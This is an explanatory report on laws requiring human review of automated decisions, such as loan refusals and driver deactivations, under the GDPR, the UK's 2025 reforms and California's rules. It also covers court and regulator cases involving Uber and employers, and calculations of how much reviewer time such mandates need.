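# Legal Requirements for Human Review of Automated Decisions and the Capacity of Reviewers

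## What human review mandates require

A human review mandate is a legal rule requiring a person to examine an automated decision before or after it takes effect. Legislators have written such rules for credit, welfare benefits, online content and immigration, where organisations use software to sort or decide large numbers of cases. The rules differ in what triggers a review and when it happens, and these two details largely determine how many cases reviewers receive.

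Suppose a woman applies on her bank's website to borrow €8,000. The bank's software scores her application from her income, debts and repayment history, and marks it for refusal because the score is below the bank's threshold. In this invented example, the bank receives 10,000 such applications a month and the software marks 3,000 of them for refusal.

### Three forms of mandate

When a rule requires review before a decision takes effect, the software's output waits in a queue until a bank employee confirms or changes it, so the bank has not yet refused the woman. She does not have to ask for the review or know about it, because the rule requires it in every case it covers. The bank's reviewers receive 10,000 files a month if the rule covers all lending decisions, and 3,000 if it covers only refusals. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which classifies the roles people play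 in running AI systems, calls this arrangement a "gate", meaning that no decision is made without the person's contribution. It counts a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine" it is, so a reviewer can fill this role without reading anything.

Under review on request, the refusal takes effect at once, and an employee looks at the file only if the woman asks. If 2% of refused applicants ask, the bank has 60 reviews a month. That number depends heavily on what applicants know. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, points out that people may not realise a machine has decided about them. The bank also has some influence, since fewer people will ask if the request form is hard to find. The 60 who ask may not have the strongest cases, and the count leaves out anyone who was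 wrongly refused but went to another lender instead of asking for a review.

The third form is standing oversight of a system, in which a person watches how the software behaves across many applications. The review is triggered by a schedule or an alarm. An employee might follow a dashboard during the day, or check 200 files at the end of each month, whether the bank handles 10,000 applications or 100,000. The woman's file will probably not be among them, and even if it is, her refusal may stand. Periodic review, as Baum and Laux describe it, changes how the system treats later cases, for example through a new threshold, but doesn't change the decision already made. The EU's AI Act requires oversight of this general kind for systems it classes as high-risk.

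Live oversight can closely resemble review before effect. Suppose the bank holds each refusal for 24 hours, during which an employee may stop it. Baum and Laux call this a "switch", because the decision goes through unless somebody acts, and they treat the step from approval to veto as a change in kind. The change matters a good deal when reviewers fall behind on their work. At a gate, where each refusal needs approval, applications pile up and customers complain, but at a switch the refusals go out unexamined and nobody outside the bank has a reason to notice.

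### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

France's data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on automated profiling. Public authorities and private firms could use profiling in such decisions, but not as the only basis. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended this second restriction to all member states. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated aspects of them such as creditworthiness, performance at work, reliability and conduct.

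The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018, and Article 22 is its rule on automated decisions. The article's first paragraph gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing and that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Article 22 covers the woman's loan.

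There are three exceptions: a solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least give the person the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where an organisation relies on an authorising law, that law must itself provide suitable safeguards, which gives the national legislature more discretion. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, also require suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

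Article 22 contains two mandates. Unless an exception applies, a person must take part in the decision before it takes effect. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the decision may be fully automated, but the person affected may ask for human intervention afterwards.

On the first of these, the EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, a case about a German credit-scoring agency, that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The wording had left room for dispute because a "right not to be subject" to something could mean a right that people have to invoke. On that reading, the bank could have automated every refusal until somebody objected.

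How much human review a lender must provide depends largely on the meaning of "necessary" in the contract exception. Banks granted loans for centuries without software, so a strict reader could argue that automation is never necessary for a loan contract. On that reading, if the bank has neither the applicants' explicit consent nor an authorising law, an employee must take part in all 10,000 decisions. If "necessary" means something looser, such as what a lender needs to answer online applications promptly, the bank must provide review only to the 60 people who ask for it.

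### The United Kingdom's replacement

The UK kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" and notes that it does not apply to decisions taken before that date.

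Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling.

Article 22B keeps a prohibition for a narrower set of cases. An organisation may not make a significant decision by machine alone if the decision uses sensitive data, unless the person has explicitly consented. The only other exception is for decisions that are necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, where there is also a substantial public interest. A separate ban covers decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for using personal data for purposes such as detecting crime.

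Everything else is allowed, subject to Article 22C, which requires the organisation to tell people about solely automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement and on how and when organisations must provide these safeguards. Erskine-Fox reports that on 31 March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on guidance to match the new articles.

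A British bank can refuse a loan by software without showing that automation is necessary, provided it doesn't use sensitive data or rely on recognised legitimate interests. It must then provide human review if the applicant asks. An EU bank that successfully relies on the contract exception has much the same duty, so for ordinary lending the UK reform removes a legal risk more than it changes the number of reviews. The reform matters more for decisions made without a contract, consent or an authorising law. Article 22 of the GDPR required human involvement in those decisions from the start, while the UK articles now mostly require it only on request.

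The text does not settle whether that later review must be "meaningful". The word appears in the test of whether the original decision was solely automated, but the safeguard in Article 22C refers only to "human intervention". A regulator or court may well read the same standard into the safeguard.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has parallel rules for law enforcement that are more explicit and include a hybrid of the forms described above. A police force may withhold the usual safeguards where it needs to, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation. It must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, "as soon as reasonably practicable". This review comes after the decision has taken effect, as in an appeal, but it covers every decision for which the force claims the exemption, and no one has to request it. The rules also count only adverse effects as significant,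 so favourable decisions do not have to be reviewed.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also have allowed a decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

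The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, accepted only part of this in their drafts. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. An explanatory note of 17 April, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the next draft preserved "the prohibition with limited exemptions". That draft put the point about contracts into a recital, a passage of the preamble that guides interpretation but is not itself a rule. The revised text of 21 May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept that recital and added no requirement on how a human reviewer should work.

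The recital could matter more to the bank than the structure does. Lenders would still formally face a prohibition, but the recital would greatly weaken the strict reading of "necessary" and, with it, the best argument that an employee must take part in every loan decision. Lenders across the EU could then safely assume that online credit decisions require human review only on request.

None of this is law yet, and Article 22 remains as it was in 2018. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). According to *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv dated 7 December 2026, Parliament has paused its work because of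 a split inside its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

### What review is for

Lawmakers and regulators give several reasons for putting a person into the process, and the reasons call for different amounts of work.

The most obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors. Suppose the software counted a debt that an applicant paid off last year. A reviewer could not find the mistake from the score alone and would have to compare her credit record with what she submitted. The EDPS considers oversight of a running system potentially the most consequential kind because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect and does harm. This supports reviewing decisions before they take effect, which also produces the most cases to review.

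A second purpose of review is to hear the person affected. Article 22 of the GDPR gives the woman a right to express her point of view, and Article 22C gives someone in her position in Britain a right to make representations. She may want to explain that her income dipped during six months of parental leave and has since recovered. Even if the software made no mistake on the data it had, she needs a reviewer who will read her explanation and can act on it. If the review takes place before the decision takes effect, she may never get the chance to offer one.

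Review is also supposed to keep someone answerable. The EDPS says effective oversight should improve accountability, but warns that adding a human must not become a way to deflect responsibility for the system's decisions. An employee's name on a refusal gives the woman someone to complain about, but if the employee had no real chance to disagree with the software, the name mainly protects the bank.

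A bank could therefore meet the third purpose, at least in appearance, while reviewing decisions too quickly to meet the first two. The EDPS, in a paper that expressly offers no legal interpretation, doubts that the mere presence of a human will prevent wrongful outcomes. It says that human judgment helps in semi-autonomous cars only if the operator has enough time to react. A loan officer's decisions are less urgent than a driver's, but she also has limited time for each one because other cases are waiting.

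### Quotas, caps and the time to review

Employers commonly manage a queue by counting cases. A throughput quota is the minimum number of cases a reviewer is expected to complete in a given period, and a workload cap is the maximum. Both can be set as a number of files per day, but they have opposite effects on the time each file gets. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer who meets a quota of 60 files spends an average of eight minutes or less on each, while a reviewer who works the full day under a cap of 60 has at least eight minutes for each. The cap does not ensure that reviewers use that time well, and if applications rise and the bank hires nobody, either decisions come later or fewer of them get a review.

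Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor the UK's Articles 22A to 22D sets a quota, a cap or a minimum time per case. The central question about these laws is whether a mandate to review also requires giving the reviewer enough time. One view is that it must, because a person who could not possibly have read the file has not been meaningfully involved in the decision. A duty to involve someone would then include a duty to give them enough time. The other view is that the legislature gave people a right to human review and left staffing to the organisation, so a heavy workload breaks no rule.

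If the bank assigns all 3,000 of its monthly refusals to one employee who works 20 eight-hour days without breaks, she has a little over three minutes for each.

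## When a person's involvement counts as review

The bank employee with three minutes for each refusal takes part in 3,000 decisions a month. If she does too little in each one, the refusals legally count as solely automated decisions. An EU bank then needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, and a UK bank must offer the safeguards in Article 22C. In California, the rules that take effect on 1 January 2027 will not apply to a business if a person is sufficiently involved in its decisions.

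### Five elements of meaningful review

Review is meaningful if the reviewer can reach a different result from the machine's. This requires authority, competence, information, independence and time.

At the bank, the employee has authority if she can reverse a refusal and grant the loan. She is competent if she understands lending and knows where the scoring software often goes wrong. She has the information she needs if she can see the application and the credit record as well as the score. Independence differs from authority because an employee with full formal power to override the software may rarely use it if her manager queries each override or her bonus depends on clearing the queue. She has enough time if she can make use of the other four conditions on each file.

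### What the legal tests require

Later courts and regulators have drawn on the reading of Article 22 in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The Working Party brought together the EU's national data protection authorities until the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced it in 2018. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, a summary from a professional association for privacy specialists, gives the example of employees rubber-stamping automatically generated profiles, that is, approving them without examining them closely enough to find errors. A decision falls outside the article if a person reviews the machine's recommendation and considers other factors before deciding.

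According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the guidelines also require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added.

The UK's Article 22A uses the word "meaningful" but mentions none of the five elements, and the only factor it requires anyone to consider is the extent of profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has supplied the detail in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which will also inform a statutory code of practice. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making*, a law firm's summary, lists the draft's conditions. The reviewer must look at the decision while it can still be changed, have the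 power to change it, understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and take the relevant data into account. She must do this for every decision, because spot checks leave some decisions with no human involvement. The bank's month-end check of 200 files would therefore not count as involvement in the month's refusals, and neither would an appeal after a refusal has taken effect. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, the final guidance was expected later in 2026.

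*Human review*, a separate ICO document in a toolkit for auditing AI systems, goes further on working conditions. It calls for reviewers with the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions, "a manageable caseload", and enough resources for reviewers to give each task appropriate time. These measures help organisations meet the regulator's expectations, but they don't define a solely automated decision. A bank with overworked reviewers would fall short of the toolkit, but a court would still have to decide whether its refusals were solely automated.

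The regulations under California's consumer privacy law cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must understand the output well enough to decide with it, must "review and analyze" both the output and whatever else bears on the case, and must be able to decide differently from the software in light of that analysis. The law firm Littler points out that the regulations do not apply at all to an employer's software if the employer meets these conditions. Otherwise, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business making significant decisions must generally let people opt out of automation or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Colorado's law, which takes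 effect on the same date, also covers software that only guides or assists a decision.

| Test | Authority | Competence | Information | Independence | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 29 Working Party guidelines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| UK Article 22A | No | No | No | No | No |
| ICO draft guidance, in Burges Salmon's summary | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ICO audit toolkit | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
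| California regulations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The toolkit is rated "in part" for information because it warns about systems whose outputs reviewers cannot interpret but does not list access to the person's file.

The three tests that describe a reviewer in any detail all include authority, competence and information. An organisation can document the first two before any cases arrive, with a job description and a training record. The time a reviewer has for each case is harder to document in advance because it changes with the number of cases waiting. With the same powers and training, an employee who had ten minutes per file in March may have three in April.

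Time may still matter indirectly. Under the EU guidelines and California's requirement to review and analyse, it seems sound to argue that someone who had too little time to read the file was not meaningfully involved. That argument needs evidence of how long a proper assessment takes.

### Uber's risk team before the Amsterdam court

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that people had made those decisions.

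According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, software searched for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information that might confirm or rule out fraud. In 2021 the district court had accepted Uber's position, which De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* summarises as a thorough investigation by a specialised team.

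The appeal court held that three of the four deactivations were solely automated, although Uber's procedure required two people on each case and prohibited them from relying on the software alone. Uber had not explained how these employees, who worked remotely from Kraków, influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to respond. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release from the organisation that brought the cases, quotes a further criticism that Uber had not made clear the employees' qualifications and level of knowledge. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent. The court concluded that Uber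 had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act".

The remaining driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed him in person before deactivating his account, and he did not dispute this. BDK Advokati reports that the court found that was enough to make actual human intervention plausible.

Uber lost because it could not show what its employees had done in these three cases. The court did not find that the risk team had ignored the files, and the published accounts contain no figures for its caseload. It is hard to hold an interview without spending some time on the particular case, whereas a protocol only sets out what reviewers should do. An interviewer can still have made up her mind beforehand, so an interview is evidence of involvement but does not prove that the decision was careful.

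The other two cases concerned drivers' requests for information. Six drivers had asked Uber about matters including how its software set pay and allocated trips, and three had asked Ola about data including a "fraud probability score" that it calculated for them. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory* that the district court had classed Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings as an automated decision in 2021. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describes the decision as fully automated and believes the ruling was the first in Europe to require a company to explain the logic behind such a decision. On appeal, the court held that Ola had wrongly refused the drivers' requests. It also rejected both companies' argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything.

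In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for confining the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš points out that an algorithm may play a crucial part even where a person decides, and prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a company that proves real human involvement no longer owes this explanation. In the interviewed driver's case, for example, the court found human intervention plausible and did not find that Uber had wrongly refused his request for information.

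In October 2023, a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the judgment in the drivers' case, and the penalties came to €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### The €825 million fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), confirmed that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the decision was dated 17 August and that the fine was the second-largest under the GDPR, after Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023.

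The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The French regulator passed it to the AP because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The AP found that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. It found that the systems also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily or, if the ratings stayed low, permanently. The AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions.

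The French regulator's notice, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations. In the 2023 dispute, by contrast, Uber had reviewers, but the court doubted that they had done much. The fine shows how expensive it can be to have no reviewer, but it gives little guidance on how good a reviewer has to be.

Uber disputes part of the finding. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), however, Uber said it "no longer" used automated systems alone to deactivate accounts permanently, which would suggest that it once did. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

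If the AP is right that there was no review, the small number of drivers makes that harder to excuse. Spending a full hour on each of the 126 drivers would have taken one reviewer about 16 eight-hour days over the whole year. The count of 126 excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, which may have been far more numerous.

Uber has appealed, and by 8 October 2026 no court had given a final decision. According to the EDPB's summary, Uber has stopped the violations. Uber says its policies now include human review and let drivers contest suspensions. But a right to contest a suspension afterwards does not make the original suspension a human decision.

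### Recruiters who read only the high scores

An organisation can also review some people's cases properly and let software decide the others. The ICO found this when it looked at how employers use software to sort job applications. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the ICO worked with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and published its findings on 31 March 2026. It held discussions and requested evidence but did not formally audit each employer's decisions, so the findings do not show how common the practice is across the country.

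Most of the employers believed that their software only supported decisions. They typically required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and manually choose who would advance. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. Employers also could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

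In the ICO's case study, software marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open every candidate's answers. She is trained to review all the scores, but in practice she concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. She had the authority to decide otherwise, but she did not use it or the information available to her.

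Dividing attention this way leaves the most harmful mistakes unexamined. If the software gives a good candidate a low score, the manager would discover it only by opening a red file. Reading the green files carefully can reveal only candidates the software overrated. A lender would have the same problem if its employees checked approvals carefully but passed refusals without checking them. In a related ruling on credit, *SCHUFA*, the court treated a score as itself a decision where the lender draws strongly on it.

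The ICO says employers can either ensure meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate, or accept that some decisions are solely automated and provide the safeguards. It does not count designing the scoring model as involvement, because that work is finished long before anyone applies.

These findings also cast doubt on what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. It also cites a survey in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO takes the low figure to mean that many systems retain some human involvement. Businesses may instead be making the same mistake as the recruiters and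 counting a click as a human decision. The surveys cannot show which explanation is right because they rely on each organisation's own view of what checking means.

### Two reviewers who agree 99 times in 100

Suppose the bank gives the same 1,000 refusals to two employees, Ana and Ben, as a trial. Ana opens every file and compares the credit record with the application. She finds ten mistakes, reverses those refusals and confirms the other 990. Ben looks only at a summary screen. For the same ten files, the screen shows a full-time job beside an income of zero, so he reverses those refusals and confirms the rest.

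Both have an override rate of 1%, the override rate being the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the automated output. That rate depends on how often the software is wrong and on how many of its errors the reviewer catches. If *e* is the software's error rate and *c* is the share of errors caught, and if the reviewer never reverses a correct refusal, then:

override rate = *e* × *c*

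The bank observes only the product of the software's wrongful refusal rate and the share of those refusals the reviewer catches. If the software wrongly refused ten people and the reviewer caught all ten, the rate is 1% × 100%, or 1%. If it wrongly refused 100 and she caught ten, the rate is 10% × 10%, which is also 1%, but 90 people are still wrongly denied loans. A very high agreement rate can therefore come from excellent software, poor review or both. Comparing the decisions file by file would not help in this trial, because Ana and Ben reached the same result every time.

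The legal tests distinguish Ana from Ben because only Ana assessed the relevant data on each applicant. Ben therefore fails California's requirement to review and analyse other relevant information, and under the ICO's approach his 990 confirmations look much like the red candidates' rejections.

In this trial, the law penalises Ben for a difference in method that harmed nobody. Ana's method is also slow. At ten minutes a file, she spent 165 hours confirming refusals that were already correct. But Ben got the right answers only because every mistake happened to show on the summary screen. If the software starts counting debts that applicants have already repaid, Ana will see the repayments in the credit records, while Ben will keep confirming the refusals. The bank will not learn this from his override rate, which may not change.

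Telling the two apart requires records of how they worked. In 2019, the ICO warned that decisions may count as solely automated where reviewers routinely agree with the system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Routine agreement is a reason to look more closely, and a reviewer in Ana's position can show evidence of her work.

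A log of overrides with reasons, which the ICO's audit toolkit recommends, would do little to distinguish Ana from Ben, because it would cover only the ten files on which they agree. The ICO has also told organisations to record whether people contest decisions and whether the outcome changes. That may reveal a faulty system over time, but Ana's and Ben's identical decisions would produce the same record.

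The useful evidence concerns the 990 confirmations. The bank could record which documents each employee opened and for how long, what questions they put to applicants, and why they let each refusal stand. The toolkit also recommends that organisations log the considerations behind reviewers' final decisions. Some of these records are easy to fake. Ben could open a credit record without reading it, or paste "file reviewed, refusal correct" into 990 boxes. He would find it much harder to write that an applicant's income fell during six months of parental leave if that fact appears only in a letter he has not opened. The bank could also add seeded cases, which have known correct answers and contain mistakes that only the full file reveals.

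Timing records are most informative when review times are extreme. If a log shows that a reviewer confirmed 990 refusals in two hours, the reviewer spent about seven seconds on each, which is not enough time to read a credit record. Spending twelve minutes on a file does not prove that a reviewer read it well.

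## How to calculate whether reviewers have enough time

An organisation can work out whether its reviewers have enough time before any of them opens a file. It multiplies the number of cases by the time each case needs and compares the result with the hours its reviewers have. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on fields such as patent examination where AI is adding to the material people must check, writes the condition as:

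*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

*V* is the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* is the reviewer time each output needs at the depth the institution requires, and *C* is review capacity, the total reviewer time available in that period. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) makes the same comparison using rates, between the number of decisions a system generates per hour and the number a person can meaningfully verify.

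Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, because nobody can do 100 hours of reading in 60 hours. The uncertain quantity is *L*, which depends on how thorough a review has to be. An understaffed organisation can always satisfy the condition on paper by deciding that a review needs less time.

### A lender with 20,000 refusals a month

Suppose a lender's software refuses 20,000 applications a month, a proper review of a refusal takes 12 minutes, and each reviewer has 120 productive hours a month. Reviewing every refusal before it takes effect requires 4,000 hours a month. Dividing that by 120 gives 33.3, so the lender needs 34 reviewers.

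The lender pays a reviewer on a 40-hour week for about 173 hours a month, but holidays, illness, training and meetings reduce the time available for reviews to 120. If the lender divided 4,000 by 173, it would hire 24 people and be ten short. Workload limits for American public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, need the same adjustment. A national study derived a maximum of 59 low-level felony cases per lawyer per year, but NAPD's *Press Release on the National Workload Study* (2023), from a public defenders' association, notes that a sustainable figure would be lower after allowing for time off, training and office administration.

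Now suppose the lender employs only five reviewers. They have 600 hours between them, or 1.8 minutes per refusal. Naito's coverage ratio, *C*/(*VL*), is 0.15, so the lender has 15% of the time it needs. It could spread that time evenly, or it could have its reviewers spend the full 12 minutes on 3,000 refusals and none on the other 17,000. The second plan probably catches more errors if the lender can tell which files are risky. But under the UK regulator's draft guidance, the 17,000 unreviewed refusals would be solely automated decisions.

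Review on request needs far fewer people. If 3% of the refused applicants ask for a review, the lender has 600 cases, which at 12 minutes each take 120 hours, all of one reviewer's month. Twelve minutes may be too low, since people who ask for a review often send explanations and documents and expect a reply. Naito counts the response, such as drafting a reasoned rejection, as part of the workload along with the judgment. If reading the extra material and replying brings each case to 20 minutes, the 600 requests need 200 hours and two reviewers.

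The lender also has to repeat the calculation as its business grows. Naito shows that if the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while hiring adds a fixed number of hours, the load eventually exceeds capacity. With 30% annual growth and no further hiring, doubling the reviewers' hours delays that point by only 2.6 years.

### Why a fully occupied reviewer falls behind

A reviewer needs more than 120 hours available to keep up with 120 hours of requests, because requests arrive irregularly. She may have nothing to review on a quiet morning, and she cannot save those hours for the following week, when 60 requests arrive in a day. If she needs every productive hour to keep up, each idle hour adds to a backlog that she has no spare time to clear.

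Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for this. It assumes a single reviewer, requests that arrive at random and independently of one another, and review times that vary widely around their average:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × average review time

Utilisation, ρ (rho), is the share of the reviewer's productive time spent on reviews. The wait is the time from when a request arrives to when she starts reviewing it, counted in her productive hours.

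| Requests a month | Utilisation | Wait as a multiple of review time | Average wait at 12 minutes per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 480 | 80% | 4 | 48 minutes |
| 540 | 90% | 9 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 570 | 95% | 19 | 3 hours 48 minutes |
| 594 | 99% | 99 | 19 hours 48 minutes |
| 600 | 100% | No limit | No stable average |

Increasing requests from 480 to 570 adds 19% to the reviewer's work but makes the average wait almost five times as long. The new average of 3 hours 48 minutes is harmless if the lender has promised an answer within a month, but it is a serious delay for review before effect if the lender has promised an answer while applicants are still on the website. At full utilisation the queue has no stable length, so waits will eventually exceed even a generous deadline.

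Uneven review times make waits longer. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use a more general version of the formula that multiplies the wait by (1 + *c*²)/2, where *c* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. Suppose nine files in ten take six minutes and the tenth takes 66. The average is still 12 minutes, but *c*² is 2.25, and the wait at 95% utilisation rises from 3 hours 48 minutes to more than six hours.

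Bartolucci and Vivo use this result to show that a tool can save time on the average task and still lengthen the queue. In their simulated example, AI assistance cuts average handling time from 60 minutes to 51, but errors the reviewer misses take a long time to repair later. The tool makes waits longer until the manual workload reaches about 76% of capacity. The lender could have a similar problem if its reviewers save a few minutes by skipping the credit record and then spend an hour on each complaint from someone wrongly refused.

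The single-reviewer formula overestimates waits for a large team. With 34 reviewers sharing one queue, somebody finishes a file about every 21 seconds, and under the same assumptions the average wait is less than 18 minutes even though the team is 98% occupied. Losing staff is the larger danger for such a team. If one reviewer resigns, the other 33 have 3,960 hours for 4,000 hours of work, and the backlog grows by 200 files a month.

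### How deadlines shorten reviews

If reviewers are short of time but still spend 12 minutes on each file, a backlog builds up. Naito calculates the backlog at the end of each period by adding new work to the previous backlog and subtracting capacity, with a minimum of zero. The lender with five reviewers would add 17,000 unreviewed refusals a month. After three months it would have 51,000, and a file at the back of the queue would wait 17 months.

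If the lender must decide every application within the month and hires no more reviewers, the number of cases and the reviewers' hours are both fixed. Only the time per review can change, and it falls to 1.8 minutes.

Deadlines can also cause a reviewer to spend much less time on some applicants' requests than on others. Suppose the only reviewer receives 720 requests in a month instead of 600, and has to close them all by the last day. She has an average of ten minutes for each. But she doesn't know at the start of the month how many will come, so she may give the first 500 their full 12 minutes. That leaves 20 hours for the remaining 220, or about five and a half minutes each.

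Managers have a reason to prefer rushed reviews to late ones. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that anyone can see when an agency has missed a deadline, while the harm from poor decisions is uncertain and emerges slowly. They studied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had no time limit for reviewing new drugs in the two decades before a 1992 law introduced deadlines. The law also let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more staff, and the agency risked losing that money if it missed the deadlines.

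The deadlines affected how long the FDA took to approve drugs. For urgent drugs, which had a six-month limit, the chance that a drug still under review would be approved was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had fallen nearly twelvefold. Drugs submitted before the law showed no such peak. When the limit for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10 in 1997, approvals began to bunch in the tenth month instead, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the bunching.

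Approval dates are only indirect evidence about review time because they do not show how many hours anyone spent on a file. Carpenter and colleagues also found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline, but Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, cite other researchers who question how robust that link is.

Cohen and colleagues found similar surges where no formal deadline applied. Across the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of drug approvals came in December, more than double the average for other months. The December surge was larger in years when regulators had approved relatively few drugs in earlier months. Cohen and colleagues attribute the surge to regulators trying to finish pending work before the new year. A lender that reports its reviewers' output at the end of each month may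 therefore see a rush of reviews just before each report, even if no law sets a time limit.

Workers also speed up because more work is waiting. KC and Terwiesch (2009), in *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety*, found that hospital staff who move patients took 30 seconds less per journey when their load rose by 20%. The queueing formula above assumes that review time stays the same however long the queue is. If reviewers speed up, the backlog may never appear, and a manager who looks only at the queue will conclude that the team has enough time.

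Hurried reviewers may cut some reviews more than others. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each piece of work, estimates the risk of an error and checks it only if the risk justifies delaying everything else in the queue. In one calculation, they made risky work more common, which lengthened the queue and raised the reviewer's threshold for checking from an 11% chance of error to 33%. The model doesn't assume she is lazy or biased; she skips checks to save time for the cases behind them. An average review time would conceal this because it combines the files she checked with those she passed unchecked.

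### Measuring the time a case needs

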